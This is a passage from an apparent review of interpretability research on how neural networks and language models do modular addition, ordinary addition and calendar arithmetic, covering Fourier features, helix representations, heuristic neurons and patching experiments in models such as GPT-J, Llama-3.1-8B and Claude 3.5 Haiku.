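| Split the network into its parts and check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention calculation without multiplying out its matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

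The second strategy takes much less work and loses only a little accuracy, so the explanation captures something important about these networks. Simplifying further quickly weakens the guarantee, even though the networks are almost always right.

Gross and colleagues trace much of the problem to what they call structureless errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One pattern in the product, which gives larger numbers higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the finished product by this pattern alone loses very little. To save work, though, a proof has to approximate each matrix before multiplying. Each approximation leaves a small remainder, and without knowing how the remainders interact, the proof has to allow for the most harmful combination. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which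 makes the guarantee useless.

In the real networks, the remainders do not add up like this. Gross and colleagues suspect that this often has no short explanation, just as there may be no particular reason why many small random errors nearly cancel. If so, the difficulty would affect any network with parts that look like noise, even if its main algorithm is simple. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

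ARC, which funded their work, is pursuing that idea. A mechanistic estimate may treat unexplained parts as unrelated to one another unless there is evidence otherwise. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works for networks with random, untrained weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the neurons' averages, their correlations and how far their values depart from a bell curve. It never runs the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

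The AlgZoo networks are narrow and trained, so this result does not directly apply to them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific, complicated departures from a bell curve much more important, and the method would need advice about which ones to track. ARC reported some progress on trained two-layer networks in 2025, but one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

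As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge for the 432-parameter network. ARC's plans depend on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

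## Do language models do ordinary addition in the same way?

Language models seem to do ordinary addition partly the way small networks do modular addition. Several of them represent numbers with Fourier features, and changing those features changes their answers. Researchers disagree about whether the models then use a single algorithm or a large collection of narrow rules. None of their explanations is as complete as the one for modular addition. A language model could share the small networks' representation without sharing their algorithm, so each needs separate evidence.

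Waves could help with ordinary addition, even though its totals never wrap round, because parts of it are modular. The last digit of a sum is the sum of the last digits modulo 10, and adding the numbers modulo 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. The inputs are also similar to those of the small networks. Many language models have a single token for each whole number up to some limit, which is 999 for Meta's Llama 3, so they too have to learn the order of the numbers, and their digits, during training.

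### Waves in the number tokens

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an early language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The model had already been pre-trained on general text, as all language models are. The researchers then trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

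The researchers looked at how each layer changes the logits. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, because 108 is even. Layer 45 works modulo 10, and most of the MLPs also favour numbers close to 108. When the researchers split these contributions into waves, they found strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and long waves that favour numbers of roughly the right size. They then removed the long or the short waves from different parts of the model and measured its accuracy.

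| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (periods above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Removing long waves from the MLPs made the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When short waves were removed from the attention heads instead, the answers were off by less than 6.

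The short waves came from pre-training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on sums alone, it had no strong short waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it a pre-trained model's number embeddings. The small modular addition networks, by contrast, learn their waves from the addition table.

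The same four researchers and a fifth later showed in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) that the waves alone are weak evidence. They found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from ordinary text. The same periods appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

A table of numbers can contain a wave that is useless for arithmetic. Suppose, for example, that a table stores each number as its last digit plus B times the number formed by the other digits. With B = 0.01, 36 becomes 6.03 and 46 becomes 6.04, so the numbers ending in 6 are close together. With B = 100, they become 306 and 406, and numbers ending in all the other digits fall between them. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both tables, but a simple classifier can pick out the numbers ending in 6 only in the first.

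Fu and colleagues found this difference in real networks. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. A simple classifier scored 85 at predicting a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It did no better than guessing on the LSTM's embeddings, even though their wave of period 10 was stronger. When the researchers replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the waves remained but the classifier failed.

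They count Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from waves. Ablations also supported the modular addition result, so this criticism doesn't overturn it. But the criticism does mean that finding waves in a language model isn't enough to show how the model adds.

Their paper also qualifies the earlier finding about training on sums alone. When numbers span several three-digit tokens, the network has to add modulo 1,000 to produce each token, and networks trained from scratch on such sums learn circular representations. With single-token numbers, the result depends on the details of training. So in this setting too, the network learns Fourier features when the task requires modular addition.

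### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the strongest case that the small networks' method carried over to language models. They tested three pre-trained models, without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three are small by current standards, with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They studied GPT-J in the most detail because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

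Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated GPT-J's internal values for a number a using nine quantities. One is a itself, and the other eight are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" calls the models' representation of numbers a helix, the shape traced by a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward, although this representation has four circles sharing one straight line. The choice of periods for the circles was partly a judgement. The paper includes a period of 100 partly because people count in tens, and the wave of period 2 appeared in an analysis of the first 360 numbers but not the first 361.

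Addition on these circles works the same way as on the dials of modular addition. The table shows the positions for 36 + 59, in fractions of a turn.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns | Possible answers at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 95 and 195 |

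The circles cannot separate 95 from 195, so the straight line has to. In principle, the circle of period 100 could make all the other distinctions, but it places 94 and 96 very close to 95. The shorter circles place them farther away. If a model scored each candidate with one equally weighted cosine per period, 95 would score 4, while 94 and 96 would score only 1.12. However, 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because they match 95 exactly on the three shorter circles. Modular addition networks avoid this weakness because each of their frequencies puts different wrong answers close to the right one.

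To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a network into another to see their effect. For example, they could run the model on 12 + 59, replace the values at the token 12 with those from 36 + 59, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. They then repeated this with values reconstructed from the helix. For comparison, they also used two other descriptions with nine quantities: a polynomial, and the nine directions in which the model's values vary most, whatever those directions represent. The table shows the largest rise at any layer.

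| Task | Actual values | Helix | Nine generic directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix preserved 86% of the effect of the actual values, compared with 73% for the generic directions. Most of the helix's effect comes from its circles, since leaving out the straight line only lowered the effect from 7.21 to 6.83. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix from the model's values did about as much damage as removing the values altogether.

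Although the helix is a good description of what GPT-J uses to add, it did worse than the generic directions on three of the five other tasks. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore contain something that these tasks need and the helix leaves out.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J then adds by a version of the Clock algorithm from small networks, in four steps:

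1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert that helix into logits.

The evidence for the overall sequence is good. At some layers, the nine quantities for a + b describe the values at the last token better than 27 generic directions do. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 are enough for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of its 28 MLPs are enough for 95% of the MLPs' effect. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 look more and more like the helix for a + b, and mostly affect later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect the logits more directly.

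GPT-J's mistakes also fit the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. By itself, this would be weak evidence for circles, because forgetting to carry also gives an answer that is off by 10. Zhou and colleagues had reported that all the errors they saw from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, which fits both explanations. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore checked whether GPT-J's answers were more often 10 too low when the last digits required a carry, and found that they were not. They instead attribute the errors to the last step, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and also slope slightly towards smaller numbers.

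The straight line is not precise enough for a model to add accurately using distances along it alone, without circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The line explained 99.7% of the variation, but adding with it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

The main gap is in step 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix for a + b appears, but they do not know exactly how the MLPs produce it. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but could not isolate that computation. Nanda and colleagues had a similar gap, which Yip and colleagues later narrowed. The evidence does not rule out the Pizza algorithm, which also starts with the positions of a and b and ends with the position of a + b, so the name "Clock" is more specific than the evidence supports.

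The case is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its representation of the first number fits a helix well, but the helix for a + b accounts for less of what happens at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs multiply two signals.

### Thousands of neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each make some answers more likely.

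"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mainly in Llama3-8B. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token's position, much as in GPT-J. From layer 16 on, the MLPs write the answer into that position. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each operation.

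The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt. Many neurons follow a rule that a person can recognise:

- A range neuron responds when a number lies between two limits. One such neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of answers in that range.
- A remainder neuron responds to numbers with a certain remainder, such as even numbers.
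- A pattern neuron responds to certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.

A few neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and some division neurons favour a small set of unrelated results. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

Ablation shows that the rules contribute to the model's accuracy. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model often still answered correctly because several rules support each answer. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important neurons.

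This mechanism sometimes fails because the neurons' combined push towards the right answer is too weak. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right. Some neurons also stay inactive for problems that their rule should cover.

In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, the final rules accumulated gradually, whereas the trigonometric method seems to arrive suddenly in grokking. The researchers found no sign of an earlier, different method, although they could only examine copies from the first one that was good at arithmetic onward.

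The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds. A neuron counts as following a rule if the rule covers 60% of the problems that activate it most, and the procedure tries many rules, including 83 remainder rules that can each apply to either number or to the result. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories, which may not be the ones the model uses.

### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

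In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs and studied its units instead of the model's own neurons. The substitute has 30 million units, but only about 235 are active at a typical token, which makes it easier to say what each one responds to. The researchers then traced how the active units influence one another on a particular prompt.

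For 36 + 59, some units respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, while others respond to the approximate size of each number. The computation then splits into parallel paths:

1. On the last-digit path, a unit for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to units for sums that end in 5.
2. On the rough path, a unit for "about 36 plus about 60" leads to units for sums of about 92.
3. Both paths raise the logit of 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

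Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path only has to be accurate to within about 5. The model also needs no separate step for carrying. A person who adds the tens digits and forgets the carry gets 85, but the rough path works with the approximate size of the whole numbers, so its estimate already includes the carry. When the researchers asked Claude how it found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

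The model needs the units for pairs of digits as an intermediate step because no unit that reads the two numbers directly can be active for every pair that adds up to 5 and for no other pair. A unit in these networks adds up a contribution from each number and is active if the total is above zero. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must also be active for at least one of those pairs, neither of which adds up to 5.

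The researchers tested the paths by suppressing units. When they suppressed the unit for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed but the rough path hardly changed, and the model answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are separable, but this account doesn't predict every digit.

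The unit for 6 and 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. It remains unexplained how Claude detects whether a text calls for addition, which the modular addition network never had to do.

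### One algorithm or many rules?

All four accounts divide addition into finding the rough size of the answer and finding an exact remainder, even though the researchers used different methods and mostly different models.

| Account | Rough size | Exact remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Long waves | Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | A straight line and a circle of period 100 | Circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 |
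| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for ranges | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns |
| Anthropic's researchers | Units for approximate sizes | Units for last digits |

The descriptions also conflict less than they seem to. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 is therefore also a combination of waves, so finding such neurons is not evidence against Fourier features. But a handful of waves cannot describe the units that Anthropic's researchers found for numbers beginning with 9 or with 95. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account "only a partial view" for a similar reason.

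The main disagreement is about whether the parts form an algorithm. One could also call the modular addition network a bag of heuristics, since each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises some logits. It counts as an algorithm because researchers can show why the neurons' contributions add up to cos w(a+b−c) for every pair of inputs. Researchers would need a similar argument to show that a language model uses an algorithm for addition. If the model's rules have irregular gaps, as Nikankin and colleagues report, there may be no short argument to find.

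Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) bring the two sides closer in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They examined Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the helix account was weakest, and used patching to find where it combines the two numbers. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the representation of either number could change the answer. Just after the MLP, this worked much less well, but replacing the representation of the sum could change the answer. This one MLP therefore seems to perform much of the computation that Kantamneni and Tegmark attributed to layers 14 to 18 in GPT-J.

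Feucht and colleagues also found Fourier features of the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To test whether the model uses these features, they set them to the values for a different sum, and the model's answers shifted towards that sum. They had to make the features ten times as strong as normal to get this shift, which they take as a sign that the features may not fully control the later layers.

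They then identified 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2% of its total, that the model uses both for addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. This resembles the small set of specialised neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' account, but the neurons are organised by period, as in a modular addition network. It is the best evidence so far that part of the algorithm carried over as well as the representation.

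### How complete are the explanations?

The clearest difference from modular addition is that the explanations of ordinary addition leave out more. Nanda and colleagues could replace 433 of 512 neurons with short formulas and leave the loss almost unchanged. In a similar test on GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark first kept the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average values. The model still solved 80% of the problems. When they also replaced the inputs of the neurons they had kept with formulas based on the helix, the model retained roughly 75% of that performance.

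The formulas are also much longer. Each has 27 adjustable numbers, for a total of about 124,000 across all the neurons. Five coefficients were enough to describe most of the modular addition network's logits.

Anthropic's account relies on substitute units that only approximate the MLPs, with an average error of about 22% on the researchers' normalised measure. Each traced computation also covers only one prompt, although the researchers found similar connections when they looked at the units active across all 10,000 two-digit sums.

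It may also be wrong to expect a single mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's outputs usually come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. Several combinations of these may each be enough for a task, with none indispensable. This would explain why the model in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments often still answered correctly after losing a whole rule. Parallel mechanisms also make it harder to show that an explanation is complete, because finding one mechanism that gives the right answer doesn't rule out others. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise allow that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

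These detailed accounts mainly cover numbers that fit into one token, and two of them cover only two-digit numbers. Even within GPT-J, the representation changes abruptly at 100. Some models split numbers differently. Google's Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a separate token for every digit, so it must also combine the digits, and the helix account does not describe how.

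## Do language models use modular addition for months and weekdays?

Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that researchers have examined most closely on this question, turns a month into a number, adds as it would for any other sum, and converts the total back into a month. It does not add months modulo 12 or weekdays modulo 7. This was surprising because the calendar had looked like the best place to find the small networks' algorithm in a language model. "Four months after November" is modular addition in everyday words, and several language models represent the months on a circle.

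### Weekdays and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles with an automatic search. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and then grouped similar patterns. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. Such circles seem to be rare, since the researchers found no other clear example among about 2,000 groups from Mistral.

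Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

One circle would be enough for a language model that can add months or weekdays. A network that adds modulo 113 combines several frequencies because 113 points on a single circle are so close together, but twelve months or seven weekdays are far enough apart.

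Engels and colleagues also showed that the circles affect the answers. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the model's values at that token to their average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the values with those from a question about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. In Mistral's later layers, they found a second circle for the day the model was about to give as its answer. They suggested the models might use an algorithm like Clock or Pizza.

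### Trouble at the end of the year

Feucht and colleagues tested that suggestion in May 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The questions covered every starting point, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The table divides the same questions first by the size of the offset and then by whether the sum runs past the end of the cycle. For example, the sum for "six months after August" runs past the end because August is month 8 and 8 + 6 is more than 12.

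| Questions | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of up to one cycle | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Offset of between one and two cycles | 49% | 51% | 45% |
| Sum stays within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Sum runs past the end of the cycle | 55% | 65% | 61% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a dial. A dial has no first or last mark, so adding four months to November takes the same turn as adding four months to January. Yet questions that cross the end of the year are much harder for Llama, and harder still when the sum passes 24.

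The model also did poorly on prompts that explicitly asked for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, even when the numbers were no larger than in the calendar questions. Engels and colleagues had seen the same in Mistral and Llama 3 8B. The model can't apply whatever method it uses for months to the equivalent problem in numbers.

### Six months after August

To find where the model combines the month with the offset, Feucht and colleagues searched each layer for a small set of directions, at most 16 out of 4,096, that carried one piece of information. They tested each set by patching. For example, if a set carried the starting month, copying its values from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

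The search pointed to the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before this MLP, swapping the starting point or the offset had the intended effect in 93 to 99% of the calendar tests. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked in 85 to 98% of the tests. The same MLP also does much of the computation in ordinary addition, which raised the possibility that the model treats a question about August as a sum.

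On this account, the model converts August to 8 and adds 6 using Fourier features with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but not 12. It uses the same periods for ordinary sums, and they suit a decimal number system. The table shows the remainders for each period.

| Period | Offset (6) | August (8) | Sum | Possible totals up to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
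| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |

The four totals in the last row correspond to April, February, December and October, so the model also needs a rough indication of the total's size. Longer periods could supply it, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they do for months. Its steering experiment includes periods of 20 and 50, but one of its measurements shows a substantial match only for periods up to 10.

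The best evidence for the account comes from patching between calendar questions and plain sums. In one direction, the researchers copied the representation of the total from "6+8=" into a question about months, expecting the model to answer February regardless of the question. Similar transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on such questions without patching.

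In the other direction, they copied the total from "six months after August" into a plain sum. The model tended to answer 14, whereas addition modulo 12 should have given 2. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers after patching, so the model had not yet taken the remainder at layer 18. Transfers from months never produced the name of a month, and they produced the expected total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers think these answers occur because calendar sums are small and the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds.

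The transfers also help explain the errors at the end of the year. Twenty months after October is June, since 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. The model gets this question wrong, but it can still output 30 when its total is patched into a plain sum. Among the month questions the model got wrong, the hidden total was right in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

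### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the total. They scored each neuron by how much of its output lay in the directions they had found for the answer, and kept those above a cut-off they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for plain addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for hours, months and weekdays were also among the 28 for addition, except one for hours.

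The table shows the effect of switching off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The calendar questions have offsets of up to one cycle, and the paper's accuracies for the unaltered model differ slightly from those above.

| Task | Unaltered model | Only the 28 neurons left on | The 28 neurons switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
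| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. The model still does far better than guessing without them, so they aren't the whole mechanism. Leaving only the 28 on introduces errors, mostly in sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

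The neurons that share a period push in different directions on that period's circle, and their combined push points to the remainder when the total is divided by the period. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons that handle odd and even totals, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the right answer.

Llama's neurons combine the two inputs in a partly new way. The small networks need many neurons together to compute a product. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In one neuron with a period of 5, the first sum responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two sums in this way for hours. None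 do for plain addition, where both sums respond to both numbers.

### What are the circles for?

Engels and colleagues' interventions were sound, but the results fit more than one algorithm. The model could add by rotating around the circle, or it could use the circle only to identify the starting month and then look up that month's number. Moving August to October's position would change the answer in the same way in both cases. The interventions therefore show that later layers get the month from the circle, but not that the model adds by rotating around it.

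Feucht and colleagues also looked for the calendar circles directly. They found one at the token for the starting day or month, but at the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence on its own, because they searched only the five directions in which the model's values vary most. Engels and colleagues had reported that Mistral's answer circle was not visible in its main directions and appeared only after they subtracted everything that depended on the day alone or the offset alone. The patching results are more convincing, because they show that totals twelve apart are still distinct at layer 18.

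The circle for the answer does affect the model's answer close to the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved the model's activations at layer 28 along a curve fitted through the weekdays. As they moved from Monday towards Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved along a straight line instead, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The model's probabilities for the seven days also form a loop, because most of the probability not given to the right day goes to the days next to it.

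Wurgaft and colleagues cite evidence that this circle reflects the statistics of the training text, which contain the same pattern of similarity between days, so it does not have to come from arithmetic. Fu and colleagues found that the waves in language models' representations of number tokens can have a similar origin.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is continuous. When they moved Llama's layer 2 values steadily round the circle, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a given day shifts Mistral's representation towards the day before, as if the circle also recorded the time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that irrelevant phrases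 such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving along the circle also barely affected the model's prediction of the hour a train would leave. These results do not rule out clock arithmetic, which needs only seven positions, but they fit the view that the circle mainly labels the days.

Much of what researchers learned from the small networks therefore reappears in Llama: Fourier features, neurons that specialise in one period, and separate sums on separate circles. Each of those sums is itself a modular addition, modulo 2, 5 or 10. But Llama does not use the small networks' method of adding directly in the cycle that the question is about, though someone who knew those networks and had seen the calendar circles could reasonably have expected it to.

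Understanding the small networks still helped. In its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, credits the discovery to earlier findings that language models represent numbers with Fourier features. It also suggests that the model uses a roundabout method because its weights are limited, so training favours reusing one addition mechanism over building another for each kind of cycle. This pressure doesn't apply to a network that only adds modulo 113.

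### How far does the finding reach?

Feucht and colleagues explain the middle of the computation better than its end. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, a step where it makes many of its mistakes. Since the model is so poor at explicit sums modulo 12, it probably isn't using a general ability to take remainders.

Weekdays are a particular problem because the week has no agreed first day. In the patching experiments, the model behaved as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best when the researchers numbered the days from Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The main periods for weekdays are 2, 5 and 10. Totals that are ten apart, such as 3 and 13, look the same at all three periods but correspond to different days.

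The steering experiment also worked less consistently than its average results suggest. The researchers identified Fourier features using only plain sums, then set those features to a new total in calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. On average, the answers followed the new totals, but again only at ten times the normal strength. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". A footnote in Goodfire's post calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

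*Algorithms in a real LLM* describes an independent attempt, with separate code, that reproduced the main steering result. The attempt found the same six periods in the same layer. Steering gave the intended answer 60% of the time for addition (chance is 4%), 55% for weekdays and 65% for months.

That reproduction used the same model, however, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently. Engels and colleagues suspected a Clock or Pizza algorithm in Mistral 7B and the earlier Llama 3 8B. Some evidence suggests that other models also begin with ordinary addition and adjust the result later. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) showed Google's Gemma-2-9B a series of sums that were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and then gave it a new sum to complete. The model followed the pattern 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced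 the outputs of six attention heads with those from a run with normal sums, it gave the ordinary total every time. They found similar heads in Mistral and two Llama models, and Gemma reused the mechanism for addition in base 8. These experiments didn't involve calendars, so they make the two-step method more plausible for other models but don't show that those models use it for months.

Even within Llama-3.1-8B, the study covers only questions that count forwards, not "four months before July" or the number of months between July and September. The model's accuracy also depended on the wording, falling from 81% to 19% when the question asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced it further, to 13%, so they seem to play a part even in a version of the task that the model usually gets wrong.

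## What carried over to models and tasks outside arithmetic?

The general methods carried over best, since researchers have used ablation and activation patching on language models with billions of parameters. The idea that a network can store a quantity on a circle or curve has also been useful outside arithmetic. But nobody has explained a language model nearly as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their small network, and in 2025 Nanda stopped aiming for that.

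### Methods that need no algebra

Fourier analysis was the hardest method to reuse. It worked on modular addition because researchers knew the task's symmetry before they looked inside the network, and nobody knows a comparable symmetry for predicting the next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a Fourier circuit for modular addition does not imply similarly clean circuits for language, planning or reasoning.

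Ablation and patching can be used on any model that has a behaviour to measure and parts to remove or swap. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), including Nanda, tested such methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, which require a model to identify both the right answer and its letter. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters chose the right text 32% of the time but the right letter only 26% of the time, about what guessing would give. The large model scored 65% on the text and 68% on the letter. The researchers studied only how the large model gets from the answer to the letter.

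Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total direct effect favouring the correct answer letter. The researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another with a different answer. The model mostly switched to the first question's letter, so this technique, called patching, worked at this scale.

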